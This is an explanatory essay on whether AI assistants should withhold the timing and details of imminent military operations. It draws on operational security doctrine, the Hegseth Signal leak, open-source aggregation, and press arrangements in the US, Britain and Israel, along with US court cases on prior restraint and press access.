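# Should AI assistants hold back the timing and details of imminent military operations?

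## What is at stake when a coming military operation is discussed?

Operational security is the practice of keeping an opponent from learning when, where, how and with what forces a military operation will take place. Armed forces do most of this work, but news editors have long helped by holding back details of imminent operations and printing them afterwards, either by agreement with governments or by their own choice. People now also ask about such operations when they use AI assistants, which are general-purpose AI systems that answer the public's questions and may search the web or run tasks. The Jerusalem Post has tested four chatbots on a question of this kind.

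An imminent operation is one that a government has decided on or that is likely within hours to weeks. Most of what an opponent would want to know about it is of little use once it is over.

### What operational security protects

Operations security dates from the Vietnam War, when a small American team, code-named Purple Dragon, investigated how the enemy was getting advance word of operations in Southeast Asia. According to the Army Study Guide, the team concluded that ordinary security programmes alone could not keep the important facts from the enemy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Operations Security* (2016), a manual of American military doctrine, uses the term "critical information" for the facts that need guarding, which are specific facts about one's own intentions, capabilities and activities that an opponent needs in order to plan and act effectively. Such facts can be classified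 or unclassified, so even an unclassified shipping schedule may be critical.

The manual's sample lists of critical information include timing, targets, troop and supply routes, assigned and reserve forces, and tactics. The precision of a detail matters as much as its subject. The Joint Chiefs ask planners whether saying that a unit will deploy in the second half of the year is the same as saying that it will leave the local airport at noon on 12 October. An opponent could learn where to wait for the unit only from the second statement.

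Information about a coming operation becomes less useful to an opponent with time. According to the Joint Chiefs, a vulnerability exists only where the opponent can collect critical information, interpret it correctly and act on it in time. Even accurate information fails the last condition if it arrives after the bombs have fallen. The hour of a raid is useless to an opponent the next morning, but the method may still matter because it may be used again. The Joint Chiefs therefore want protection to continue after an operation, and cite the dangers that forces faced while withdrawing from Iraq and Afghanistan.

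A case from March 2025 shows how quickly information about a coming strike loses its value. At 11:44 on 15 March, Washington time, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent a message about coming air strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, to a group chat on the commercial messaging app Signal. The group had 19 members, including The Atlantic's editor-in-chief, Jeffrey Goldberg, who had been added by mistake. The strikes began at about 13:45. The DoD Inspector General (2025), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that Hegseth had sent the number of manned aircraft and their strike times two to four hours ahead. Had the Houthis seen the message, they might have countered the aircraft or moved people and equipment, according to a passage quoted in JNS's *Hegseth risked operational security in Yemen strikes, Pentagon report finds*. Montalbano (2025), in *DOD IG*, quotes the watchdog's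 further point that American pilots might have been harmed. Hegseth had the authority to declassify the material, as PBS's *Read the full report on Hegseth's use of Signal* notes, but declassifying it would not have reduced the risk to the pilots.

The Atlantic left the details out of its first article, on 24 March. After officials insisted that nothing in the chat was classified, the magazine printed the details on 26 March. That was eleven days after the strikes, when the strike times could no longer help anyone prepare.

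The Joint Chiefs consider it seldom realistic or worthwhile to try to deny an opponent all information. An opponent who notices a precaution may also conclude that an operation is imminent. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 5205.02E* (2012), a standing directive on operational security, places the duty of secrecy on the department's own personnel, so what a newspaper or an AI company owes is a separate question.

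### Leaking, repeating and inferring

Someone can reveal details of an operation by passing on an unpublished leak, by repeating what is already in print, or by inferring from public material a fact that nobody has leaked or printed. If Goldberg had posted the strike times at noon on 15 March, the Houthis would have gained something they could hardly have found elsewhere. Once The Atlantic had published them, repeating them elsewhere changed little. An AI assistant seldom has a leak to pass on unless a user supplies one. It mostly repeats and infers, and inferring is harder to judge than repeating because there is no leaker to blame and no earlier publication to point to.

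Open-source intelligence is drawn from material that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as news, satellite images, flight data and social media. Commercial satellite images, technical data and social media helped expose Russian deployments well before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, according to *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, a chapter from the Washington think tank CSIS. The term is sometimes used loosely for work that also draws on material that isn't strictly open. In one of the chapter's best-known examples, the investigative group Bellingcat relied partly on leaked telephone records to identify the Russian agents who had poisoned the dissident Alexei Navalny.

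Harmless public facts can reveal something sensitive when someone combines them. This aggregation effect gives open sources much of their power. In an invented example, two states are quarrelling over an island. A ferry company cancels its Thursday night sailings. The hospital in a naval port postpones routine surgery from Friday. A birdwatcher posts a photograph that happens to show two landing ships loading vehicles. The harbour office's annual tide table lists a high tide just before dawn on Friday. An editor would publish any one of these items without hesitation, but together they suggest a landing on the island at first light on Friday.

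The same signs would fit a naval exercise equally well. CSIS notes that an internet sleuth can be first with the news "and very wrong". A confident wrong answer could itself cause harm if it led islanders to flee needlessly or the other side to fire first.

American courts call the aggregation argument the mosaic theory. The legal scholar David Pozen calls it a basic precept of intelligence gathering in a 2005 article (abstract in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*). In *CIA v. Sims*, quoted in emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion*, the Supreme Court said that what seems trivial to the uninformed may matter greatly to someone with a broad view of the scene. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, finds the theory uncontroversial as a statement of fact but notes that people usually offer it as an argument. According to Just Security, the US government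 has increasingly used it since the September 2001 attacks to refuse requests for records.

The argument has no clear limit. If any fact might complete somebody's picture, an official can justify withholding any fact. The Joint Chiefs come close to conceding this when they write that nobody can specify in advance which items on a website will become critical when combined with items from elsewhere. The aggregation effect is real, but it is a poor reason to suppress single facts like the ferry notice. It applies much more directly to combining them, which used to take a patient analyst. Now, according to CSIS, a curious person who asks good questions can have AI find and sort the data.

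### Who asks

People can ask "Will there be a strike this week?" for very different reasons. Residents near a likely target need to decide whether to leave, and a day's notice may be worth more to them than any later account. Soldiers' families want to know when someone will ship out or come home. The Joint Chiefs say that opponents watch how military families behave, so a relative's worried post can give them a clue. Reporters ask to confirm or rule out a story, and voters ask because their government may be about to start a war in their name.

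Traders and gamblers can make or lose money on whether and when a military operation happens. Bettors on Polymarket, a website where users bet on real events, staked nearly $2 billion on military actions during the Iran war of 2026, according to Task & Purpose's *Military insiders may be betting on operations more than previously known*. Some bettors seem to have known more than others. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (2026) reports that in the hours before the US-Israeli strike on Iran of 28 February 2026, six newly created accounts together earned about $1.2 million on a contract that paid out if the United States struck by that date. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Profiting from War* describes a user who took odds of about one to ten and won over $100,000 when bombs fell on Fordow, an Iranian nuclear site.

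Such timing can come from luck or good inference as well as from a leak. In one case, prosecutors allege a leak. The accused is Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier who helped plan and carry out the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Roberts (2026) in *Feds charge U.S. Army soldier who made $400,000 from Polymarket bets*. Van Dyke denies guilt. On 7 December 2026, Cohen (2026) reported in *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster* that the trial was due to open that day.

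Betting also makes it harder to tell a leak from a public fact. Insiders who bet on a strike can push up the market price, which everyone can see. An assistant that reports the odds of a strike is repeating published information, but some of that information may have started as a secret.

The opponent also asks about coming operations. The Joint Chiefs quote a manual that police found on a suspected terrorist's computer in Manchester in May 2000, which claims that at least 80% of information about an enemy can be gathered openly and legally. The figure is a boast rather than a measurement, but the manual shows that hostile readers deliberately use public sources. An assistant cannot tell from a question's wording alone whether a resident or an air-defence officer is asking.

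### Lives on both sides, and the public's claim to know

Keeping an attack secret may save the pilot carrying it out, but disclosing it may save a family living beside the target. The law of war already contains this conflict. *Warning Civilians Prior to Attack under International Law* (Sharvit Baruch and Neuman, 2011) traces the attacker's duty to warn civilians from the Lieber Code of the American Civil War to Additional Protocol I of 1977, which requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians "unless circumstances do not permit". Ninety states voted for that article and none against. The exception also dates back to the Lieber Code, which includes the sentence "Surprise may be a necessity."

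Commanders have often warned civilians only in general terms. In the Korean War, United Nations forces advised civilians to keep away from war-supporting industries but left out details that could have alerted the air defences around a specific target. A US Army handbook of 2010 expressly allows warnings that give neither time nor location. Sharvit Baruch and Neuman, who were a retired and a serving Israeli military officer when they wrote, defend much of this latitude. They also accept that a warning must let people protect themselves, and a vague warning can fail to do that. Yugoslav authorities apparently received a warning before NATO bombed the Belgrade television building in April 1999, but the attack came eleven days later, when civilians were inside. Critics argued that the threat no longer seemed credible by then. NATO officials reportedly said that a specific warning would have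 endangered the pilots.

The *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), or Tshwane Principles, are the fullest statement of the public's claim to know. They are guidance for lawmakers and do not bind states, but they have some standing. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *The Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), 22 organisations drafted them in consultation with more than 500 experts. A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2013) welcomed them. Under the Principles, a state may keep information about defence plans and operations secret only while it is "of operational utility", meaning while an enemy could use it. The Principles set a strong presumption that the public should learn of a decision to take military action, its general size and scope, and the reasons for it,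 including any evidence that the stated reasons were mistaken. The same presumption covers information people need to protect themselves from an imminent threat, even one that a state's own actions create.

Under the Principles, among public authorities, only those responsible for national security may cite it as a ground for withholding information, and a business needs explicit authorisation or confirmation from one of them to do so. The Principles concern access to official information, so they do not govern an answer that an assistant assembles from ferry notices and tide tables. Still, they count against a company deciding alone what national security requires.

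The American doctrine, the practice of warning and the Tshwane Principles serve different ends, but all separate the general fact that force is coming from details of the time, place and units involved. That distinction is a promising place to draw a line, but it does not settle every case. In a surprise raid, even the general fact is secret. Residents may need more than the general fact, since "some time this month" does not tell them which night to sleep elsewhere. Whether secrecy protects or endangers people also depends partly on whose operation it is. Before the invasion of Ukraine, the United States publicised Russia's plan of attack. The disclosure failed to deter Russia, though CSIS credits it with helping to rally allies to Kyiv.

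An AI assistant has to answer a stranger in seconds, whereas an editor could consider each story separately and usually knew where the information had come from. Should the assistant withhold the timing and details of an imminent military operation? If so, which details should it withhold, and for how long? Does it matter whether it would be leaking, repeating or inferring them?

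## How did governments and the press agree on what to hold back?

Governments and news organisations have several times agreed in writing which details of military operations to withhold, and who decides cases the list does not settle. The American press and radio followed a wartime code from 1942 to 1945. British editors have taken advice from a joint committee since before the First World War. Israeli editors have an agreement with a military censor who can also compel them. Reporters who travelled with American units into Iraq in 2003 signed ground rules. The American code and the British system are forms of voluntary censorship, in which publishers agree to withhold listed kinds of information though no law requires it.

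### The American wartime code

President Franklin Roosevelt set up the Office of Censorship on 19 December 1941, twelve days after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. His order let the office's director censor mail, cables and radio messages crossing the American border "in his absolute discretion", but gave him no such power over what Americans printed or broadcast at home. Roosevelt relied on persuasion for that, and in a letter of 27 January 1942 he directed Byron Price, the head of the office, to coordinate the efforts of press and radio to withhold military information voluntarily. Investigators later attached both documents to an FBI memorandum, *Newspaper Story Carried in Chicago Tribune and Other Papers Concerning Midway Battle* (1942).

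Price had been a senior editor at the Associated Press. The office issued its first Code of Wartime Practices for newspapers in January 1942, and a separate one for broadcasters. The office drafted the lists, and newsrooms agreed to follow them. *Wartime Censorship of Press and Radio* (Summers, 1942) reprints a description by John Sorrells, one of Price's assistant directors, who called the arrangement a "gentlemen's agreement".

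By December 1943 the radio version, the Office of Censorship's *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* (1943), had reached its third revision. It asked stations to hold back the type and movements of Army, Navy and Marine units, including their strength, routes and schedules and when they would board ship. Stations were also to hold back the identity, position, cargo, and port and time of arrival of ships, and the disposition, missions, movements and strength of air units. They could still name men in training camps at home. They could also name soldiers abroad, but not their units, once the government had announced that American forces were in the area.

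The ships clause also applied to enemy vessels. A confidential note to stations, dated 8 June 1942, helps explain why. The office asked them not to broadcast anything about naval dispositions in the Pacific that would show prior knowledge of the enemy's movements. Japan could have learned from an accurate report of its ships' positions that the Navy was tracking them.

Every request in the code let stations broadcast the listed information once an "appropriate authority" had released it. For several subjects, the code named that authority. For example, the commander in the combat zone could release news of damage to military targets on land, and the Justice Department could release news of interned enemy aliens. The office argued that timing matters in war and that the government is best placed to judge it. The newspaper code's ships clause, as amended in June 1942, also let papers print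 ship movements that had already been made public outside the continental United States.

The office also worried that reporters could work out secrets they hadn't been told. It warned stations against reporting unreleased facts "under the guise of opinion, speculation, or prediction". It asked them not to reveal a possible future operation by identifying a person or group known for a specialised activity. In February 1944 it asked to see any report about the printing of money for use in European countries, which might hint at Allied plans. A confidential note of 1945 covered "guesses" as well as information about the time and place of the next meeting of Allied officials. Baseball announcers could say that a game was off, but not that rain had stopped it, because the weather was on the list.

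Rules against inference are hard to write without giving something away. In 1943 the office asked newsrooms not to mention war experiments involving atomic energy, and listed related substances to avoid, including uranium and heavy water. An editor who had never thought about atomic weapons could guess from this request that the government was considering them. The office could take that risk because it trusted the newsrooms to keep its notes confidential. A company that published the same list as a rule for its AI assistant would give that clue to anyone who read it.

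Editors made the first decision themselves. The office suggested that they ask, "Is this information of value to the enemy?" If they were unsure, they could check the code and then call the office, which had staff on duty day and night. N. R. Howard, who ran the press side, told the FBI that whenever he had any doubt about clearing a story, he referred it to the Army or the Navy. But he thought the Chicago Tribune's story about the Battle of Midway, which the FBI was then investigating, was so borderline that his office should do nothing.

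War correspondents had less freedom. In the usual agreement with the Navy, a reporter promised to obey the commanding officer, submit stories to a military censor both in the field and after coming home, and waive claims for injury. In exchange, the reporter could go where the fighting was.

Editors at home avoided compulsory censorship and gained some protection from other officials, such as local base commanders. The Office of Censorship told stations at the front of the 1943 code that they could appeal to Washington at once if anyone else made an unreasonable request. It added, "Much confusion would be avoided if such appeals were more frequent."

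The code allowed less information to people living near a target. Stations were not to warn of an impending air raid unless the military authorised it. The Army planned to order stations off the air when an attack seemed imminent, and the office feared that listeners would come to rely on radio warnings that would not arrive. After a submarine attacked the Californian coast, the office also asked stations to be vague about where shells had landed, with "over the Los Angeles area" being precise enough, because enemy forces often missed when they were unsure of the exact place. Stations could describe an attack in general terms without clearance, provided they left out military targets, exact routes and defensive measures.

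The code lasted until August 1945, when Japan surrendered and the office closed. The office relaxed parts of it earlier, and in October 1943 it lifted most restrictions on weather news, citing improved defences. The press could also print individual details during the war, as soon as the appropriate authority released them.

### Britain's DSMA notices

The British system began in peacetime. In August 1912 the senior civil servant at the Admiralty called officials and newspaper associations to a conference about a joint committee on naval and military news in an emergency. The committee formed that year, and from January 1913 editors could ask the Admiralty or the War Office for advice about doubtful items. Many people still call the committee's notices D-notices, though a 2015 review renamed them Defence and Security Media Advisory (DSMA) notices.

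A senior Ministry of Defence official chairs the DSMA Committee, and one of its media members is vice-chair. Allison, in *How the DSMA balances security and privacy with press freedom*, counts 19 media members and five from government. The government pays the costs, but according to the committee's *How the system works*, officials may not issue a proposed notice without the media members' consent.

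When officials wanted the notices to cover counter-terrorism policing, the media side took nearly four years to agree, according to the DSMA Committee's minutes of November 2024. Before agreeing, the editors set conditions, which are recorded in the committee's minutes of April 2024. The change would apply only to threats to national security or danger to life, ordinary crime reporting would continue as before, and the committee would keep the change under review.

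The DSMA Committee has five *Standing notices*, which cover military operations, weapons, special forces and intelligence agencies, sensitive sites, and people in sensitive jobs. In the first, *Military Operations, Plans & Capabilities*, the committee asks editors to seek advice before disclosing material on such subjects as current and future operations, contingency plans, operational movements and the readiness of units about to go into action. The notice does not ban publication, and an editor who asks for advice may still publish everything.

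The committee's Secretary, at present a retired brigadier, Geoffrey Dodds, gives the advice. The Ministry of Defence pays the Secretary's salary, but the post serves both sides of the committee. The Secretary consults the department concerned and suggests changes to a story, but has no authority to give rulings. The DSMA Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the sanctions as "None, except those of argument and persuasion." Dodds told Allison that no journalist would speak to the Secretary if the Secretary could impose sanctions. The government can still go to the police or to court on its own, and following the Secretary's advice does not protect an editor from the Official Secrets Act.

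Preventing official embarrassment is not a valid reason for the advice, and the advice does not apply to information that is already widely available. The DSMA Committee's *About the system* lists earlier publication by major newspapers, broadcasters and news agencies, and "prominence on major internet search engines", as factors in deciding what is widely available. A fact that appears only on an obscure website may therefore still be worth holding back.

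After activists broke into the air base at Brize Norton in June 2025, investigative journalists prepared a story on weak points in the fences around several bases. They had their own photographs and public imagery from Google Earth, but the Secretary still advised against showing the weak points and their locations. According to the DSMA Committee's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2025), the editor ran the story without identifying the bases, their locations or the vulnerable sections. The public learned that the fences were poor, but an intruder would still have had to search for the gaps. The Secretary treated finding and assembling the material as work that could itself do harm, and an AI assistant can do the same kind of work.

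Advice on operations draws a similar line between what is visible to everyone and what is not. After the American raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, a defence editor planned to report that American special forces aircraft had landed at RAF Fairford, an air base in England, and that British special forces had taken part in the raid. The Secretary's office did not object to a report on the large build-up at Fairford but advised against speculating about the British role, according to the DSMA Committee's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2026). In 2024, during the war in Lebanon, the committee's chairman said that ships moving into position for a possible evacuation of civilians were "impossible to hide", but that a few reconnaissance personnel on the ground would be in danger if the press revealed them. The committee had sent editors a special notice about such small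 deployments, and nobody repeated the story that had caused concern.

The DSMA Committee's minutes of April 2025 record a less comfortable case. During the murder trial of a police marksman, the government put an army unit on standby because it feared that other firearms officers would give up their armed duties if the court convicted him. Journalists who knew of the plan took advice and did not publish it, over concerns that the news might inflame tensions. The notice on operations lists contingency planning, but its stated aim is to keep military knowledge from an adversary, and it is hard to see who the adversary was. Voters had a fair claim to know that soldiers might stand in for armed police. The court acquitted the officer, so the plan was never needed.

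It is easier to measure how often the system is used than how well it works. The DSMA Committee (2026) counted 52 requests for advice between late October 2025 and mid-April 2026. Only 19 of the 52 came from the media, and three concerned current or recent military operations. The previous half-year had 59 requests, seven of them about operations (DSMA Committee, 2025). Yet the chairman described the winter of the Maduro raid and the war in the Gulf as one of the busiest periods on record, and the media members said they were surprised there had not been more requests. Editors may know the rules so well that they seldom need to ask, or they may not think of asking.

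Editors who take part can get confidential advice at any hour. They can also publish most of a story, because the Secretary may want only a name or a place removed, whereas a court injunction tends to stop the whole story. When a depth gauge failed on a nuclear-armed submarine, for example, the press could report the failure but left out the depths. The committee's media members also hear a briefing on current operations at its meetings. The April 2026 briefing focused on American operations in the Persian Gulf, and the DSMA Committee called it "as open as possible given the classifications involved".

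The committee has had little success with internet companies. The DSMA Committee's minutes of November 2018 describe renewed efforts to reach Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. The media members doubted that these were the right companies to pursue and said that the committee should first decide what it expected to achieve. In the November 2019 minutes, the Secretary reported that the approach to Facebook had "come to nothing". Members thought that social media companies would be hard to engage as long as they insisted that they were platforms rather than publishers. Dodds later told Allison that the companies he spoke to had understood the system, but that the idea never went to anyone more senior. Techdirt's *UK Military Censors Dismayed US Tech Companies Won't Do More Censoring* quotes another interview, in which he said he was still trying to gain access to the "tech giants",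 among them Meta and Google.

The companies' absence matters because the system applies only in Britain. If American media publish details of a joint operation, the information becomes widely available and the Secretary can no longer advise British editors to withhold it. AI companies have not so far come up in the DSMA Committee's published discussions, and the minutes of its November 2025 and April 2026 meetings do not mention AI. The closest reference is in the committee's latest half-yearly summary, which lists "Editorial Standards in the Age of AI", an event held by the press regulator IPSO, among those the secretariat took part in. The committee set its next meeting for 12 November 2026.

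The British model has also proved hard to copy. Australia had a similar system, which fell into disuse. Two Australian academics who hoped to revive it visited the committee in 2024, and Dodds concluded that the time was not right. He thought that Australia's severe secrecy laws left little room for a voluntary system, and that the government and the media did not trust each other enough.

### Israel's military censor

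Israel combines severe law with a negotiated agreement. The British authorities in Palestine issued the law, the Defence (Emergency) Regulations, in 1945, and Israel kept it after independence in 1948. It lets the censor, an army officer, demand to see material before publication and ban whatever the censor thinks harmful to defence or public safety. On paper, this power is far wider than the power Price had over the American press.

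An agreement with the country's editors limits the use of that power. It dates from the early years of the state and was last thoroughly revised in 1996. News organisations submit items on listed security subjects to the censor, who is supposed to leave political argument and opinion alone. Under a 1989 Supreme Court ruling, the censor should stop an item only when it is nearly certain to cause real harm to security. An editor who objects can go to a panel of three, with one member from the press, one from the army and one from the public, who chairs it. The agreement gave editors a hearing before this panel instead of a criminal court and, for many years, confidential briefings from ministers and generals.

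News organisations are not allowed to show where the censor has cut a story, so readers cannot tell what was removed. The Israeli magazine +972 has obtained yearly totals through freedom of information requests. In 2023 the censor banned 613 items and cut parts of 2,703. In 2024 it banned 1,635 and cut parts of 6,265, so it intervened in about 38% of the 20,770 items submitted. The war in Gaza explains much of the increase, because more of the news concerned the army. The totals do not show how many interventions protected an upcoming operation.

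The list of restricted subjects can reach well beyond operations. The Intercept, an American news site, published an instruction the censor gave the media early in the Gaza war. Its eight subjects included operational details and intelligence, but also leaks from the security cabinet. Such leaks may reveal a plan of attack or a quarrel between ministers, and the press has its strongest claim to publish when they reveal a quarrel.

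During the war with Iran in June 2025, Israel tightened its rules on reporting where missiles had landed. Broadcasters needed the censor's written approval to show impact sites, and an order on hits at or near military sites also applied to people posting on social media and in chat groups. The reasoning was the same as in the American note about the Californian coast, that a gunner who learns where a shot fell can correct the next one. While firing continues, details of a past attack can therefore help the enemy aim the next.

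The Israeli censor has tried harder than the British committee to cover online publication, and has the legal power to do so. In 2016 it told about thirty bloggers and managers of Facebook pages to submit posts on security matters in advance. Foreign publication remains a gap, because Israeli outlets can often report otherwise censored material if they attribute it to foreign media. The phrase "according to foreign reports" has become familiar in Israeli news.

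### The ground rules for embedded reporters in 2003

Before the invasion of Iraq, the Pentagon offered news organisations places for reporters to live and travel with military units. Officials discussed the plan with the Washington bureau chiefs of the main outlets, then issued public affairs guidance in February 2003. Every reporter had to sign the ground rules in that guidance before joining a unit, and about 600 did.

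The guidance listed what reporters could publish as well as what they could not. Reporters could give approximate troop strengths, the types of forces involved, the number of air missions flown and the location of targets already under attack. They could describe the time, place and results of earlier missions in general terms. They could not publish information about future operations or about operations that commanders had postponed or cancelled. Reporting a postponed raid can do harm because the raid may still take place. Reporters also could not give exact numbers for smaller units, or specific locations unless the command had released them. During a battle, they had to leave out troop movements and positions if reporting them would put lives at risk.

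An embargo is an agreement to delay publication until a stated time or event, and the military and the press relied heavily on embargoes in 2003. Commanders could impose one only for operational security and had to lift it as soon as the security problem had passed. At the start of the war, for example, embedded reporters could not broadcast live from airfields or ships until the first wave of strike aircraft had returned safely, unless the unit's commander allowed it earlier. Because the embargo ended when the pilots were out of danger, nobody had to guess in advance how long it should last.

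Unlike the correspondents of 1942, embedded reporters did not have to submit their stories to a censor. Instead, the Pentagon expected units to control what reporters saw and heard. If a story required especially sensitive information, a commander could offer access on condition of a security review, which the reporter was free to refuse. The reviewer could ask the reporter to remove sensitive details or delay the story, but could not make editorial changes. The guidance also prohibited using the restrictions to suppress embarrassing or negative news.

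The commander on the scene decided doubtful cases, and disputes went up the chain of command to the Pentagon's public affairs office. Officials were to ask "why not release" a fact rather than why release it, and to answer within minutes where possible. Reporters who broke the rules could lose their place in the unit, a serious threat to those who wanted to cover the war from the front, but one that didn't apply to reporters who had never joined a unit. Critics also pointed out that reporters who depended on soldiers for their safety might find it hard to write about them with detachment, which the ground rules could not prevent.

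### The four arrangements compared

In the table, duration means how long a listed detail normally stayed out of the news.

| | Legal force | Scope | Arbiter | Duration | Incentive for the press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Code of Wartime Practices, 1942–45 | Voluntary at home; compulsory censorship of messages crossing the border | Troops, ships, planes, weather, war production and more, including some guesses | The editor first, then the Office of Censorship, with doubtful cases going to the Army or Navy | Until an appropriate authority released it, or the war ended | No compulsory censorship at home; advice at any hour; appeal against other officials' demands |
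| British DSMA notices, since 1912 | None; separate secrecy laws still apply | Five standing notices, including current and future operations | The editor, after optional advice from the Secretary | No fixed term; advice lapses once the information is widely available | Confidential advice; most of the story survives; briefings for committee members |
| Israeli military censor, since 1948 | Binding, under emergency regulations that an agreement softens | Listed security subjects, widened in wartime | The censor, then a panel of three, then the Supreme Court | Until the censor allows it; foreign publication often opens the way | A panel instead of a criminal court; for many years, confidential briefings |
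| US embedding rules, 2003 | A signed condition of access | Future, postponed and current operations; exact numbers and places | The commander on the scene, then the Pentagon | Until the security problem passed, such as the aircraft's safe return | A place with a unit at the front; no routine review of stories |

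## What could governments do to those who published?

The American wartime code and the British notices relied on consent. A government that cannot get consent can pressure a news organisation, shut its reporters out, ask a court to stop a story, or prosecute after the story appears. Courts limit each of these steps differently, and American judges are strictest about orders that stop a story in advance.

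### Pressure and loss of access

Officials may ask an editor to hold a story and complain if the editor refuses, but they may not threaten to use government power. *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned a New York regulator who allegedly pressured insurers to stop doing business with the NRA, a gun lobby. The US Supreme Court asked whether someone could reasonably take the regulator's conduct, in context, as a threat meant to punish or suppress speech. Such a threat can be hard to prove, because an official who regulates a company or buys from it seldom needs to state it explicitly.

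An American F-15E fighter came down over Iran on 3 April 2026, and news outlets reported that one of its two crew members was still missing. Three days later President Donald Trump threatened to jail a journalist unless the outlet revealed its source, according to Cancryn's *Trump threatens to jail unspecified reporter over airmen rescue leaks*. He accused the reports of putting the rescue at risk, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Threatens to Jail Journalists Who Reported on Pilot Rescue* (2026). Salon (2026) disputed that the story depended on a leak, since the F-15E is a two-seat aircraft. Anyone who had heard about the first rescue could infer from the number of seats that a second person had been aboard, but not whether rescuers had found that person yet.

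American courts can jail a reporter who defies an order to name a source. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court refused to excuse reporters from testifying before grand juries, so Trump's threat had some legal basis. The same threat would achieve little against an AI assistant that had only counted the seats, because the assistant would have no source to name.

Officials can withdraw access without going to court first. In October 2025 the Pentagon told reporters that they could lose their building passes if officials judged them a "security or safety risk". One ground for that judgment was asking military staff for information the department had not cleared for release, even if it was unclassified. Reporters had to sign a statement that they understood the rules. Singh (2026), in *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for journalists*, reports that only one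 of the 56 outlets in the Pentagon Press Association agreed. Reporters who would not sign gave up their passes.

The New York Times sued and won the first round on 20 March 2026. In *The New York Times Company v. Department of Defense* (2026), Judge Paul Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the rules were too vague to satisfy the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. The rules covered "controlled unclassified information", a label with 113 categories that can include some operational security information. A reporter cannot know before asking a question whether the answer will fall into one of them. Friedman relied on a 1977 case in which an appeals court found "reasons of security" too vague a ground for refusing a White House press pass. The appeals court added that a standard based on physical danger to the president would be clear enough.

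Friedman also found that the rules breached the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the press, because they favoured reporters who would publish what the Pentagon liked. The department had let the activist Laura Loomer appeal for tips while objecting to a nearly identical appeal in the Washington Post. Friedman accepted that the government must protect war plans, and a narrower rule might have survived. The 2003 ground rules for embedded reporters, for example, were specific enough for a reporter to check a story against them.

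On the next working day the Pentagon issued new rules that closed the press workspace inside the building and let reporters in only with an escort. The department's lawyers said the revision had "safe harbors" for routine newsgathering (TheWrap). The Department of Defense (2026) also argued that a government may restrict entry to its own offices if the restrictions are reasonable and neutral between viewpoints. Friedman ordered the department to restore the newspaper's access. On 27 April a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to suspend the part of his order about escorts (*New York Times Company v. United States Department of Defense*, 2026). The majority thought the escort rule probably fell outside Friedman's original ruling, which had not dealt with escorts. It did not decide whether the rule was constitutional.

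The Pentagon's evidence that reporters endangered security was mixed. Its press secretary said in a declaration that journalists had obtained sensitive or classified information, including operational plans, often on a monthly basis, and partly blamed their being able to walk around unescorted. But earlier in the same lawsuit, the department had accepted that the regular presence of reporters posed no security risk. The D.C. Circuit took the declaration as support for a real security interest, though its order doesn't mention any operation that was harmed.

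The Times then challenged the escort rule in a second suit, also called *The New York Times Company v. Department of Defense* (2026). Its reporter Julian Barnes testified that he now needed a separate appointment and escort for each conversation with press staff. On 30 June Friedman blocked the rule, finding that the Pentagon had probably adopted it to retaliate against the newspaper. On 16 July the D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended that decision too, again by two to one, in *New York Times Company v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). The majority doubted that a rule applied evenly to all reporters could count as retaliation against one newspaper. Judge Garcia, dissenting, thought that a threat to every reporter might discourage speech even more than a threat to one. The order kept the escort rule in force during the appeal, with the last brief due on 18 September 2026 and oral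 argument to follow.

These rulings concern access to the Pentagon building, and the Times kept covering the Pentagon from outside, though with more difficulty. Friedman noted that in 1971, when the government badly wanted to stop publication of the Pentagon Papers, it went to court and did not restrict reporters' passes.

### Orders that stop a story

A prior restraint is a legal order that forbids publication in advance, rather than punishing it afterwards. The leading American case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Minnesota had used a nuisance law to close the Saturday Press, a Minneapolis scandal sheet that accused officials of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court overturned the order by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes still allowed prior restraint in a few exceptional cases, and thought nobody would question a government's power in wartime to prevent publication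 of "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops".

The case did not involve ships or troops, so the remark was an aside that did not bind later courts. But they have treated it as a real exception. The exception covers much the same details as the Office of Censorship's 1942 list and comes close to describing the timing and details of an imminent operation.

Forty years later the government tried to stop publication of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam up to 1968. The New York Times began printing extracts in June 1971, and the Nixon administration obtained temporary orders that stopped the series for about two weeks. On 30 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the Times and the Washington Post. In a short unsigned opinion, the Court said only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a restraint on publication.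 All nine justices also wrote separately, so the tests that lawyers quote come from individual opinions.

Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White, could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Justice William Brennan wanted proof that publication would inevitably, directly and immediately cause harm like endangering a troopship already at sea, and complained that the government had shown only what "could", "might" or "may" happen. Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas would have allowed no restraint on the newspapers.

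The strike times in Hegseth's Signal message come much closer to Brennan's example of a troopship at sea than anything in the Pentagon Papers did, because pilots were about to fly. But even then, the Pentagon's watchdog wrote only of what might have happened. A government would have a much weaker case against an inference from ferry notices and tide tables, because the inference may be wrong and it would be hard to prove that publishing an uncertain forecast is certain to cause damage.

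The closest American precedent for an answer assembled from open sources is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print the result. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons design and expressly allows injunctions. It argued that it could censor even public facts if they became dangerous when "drawn together, synthesized and collated".

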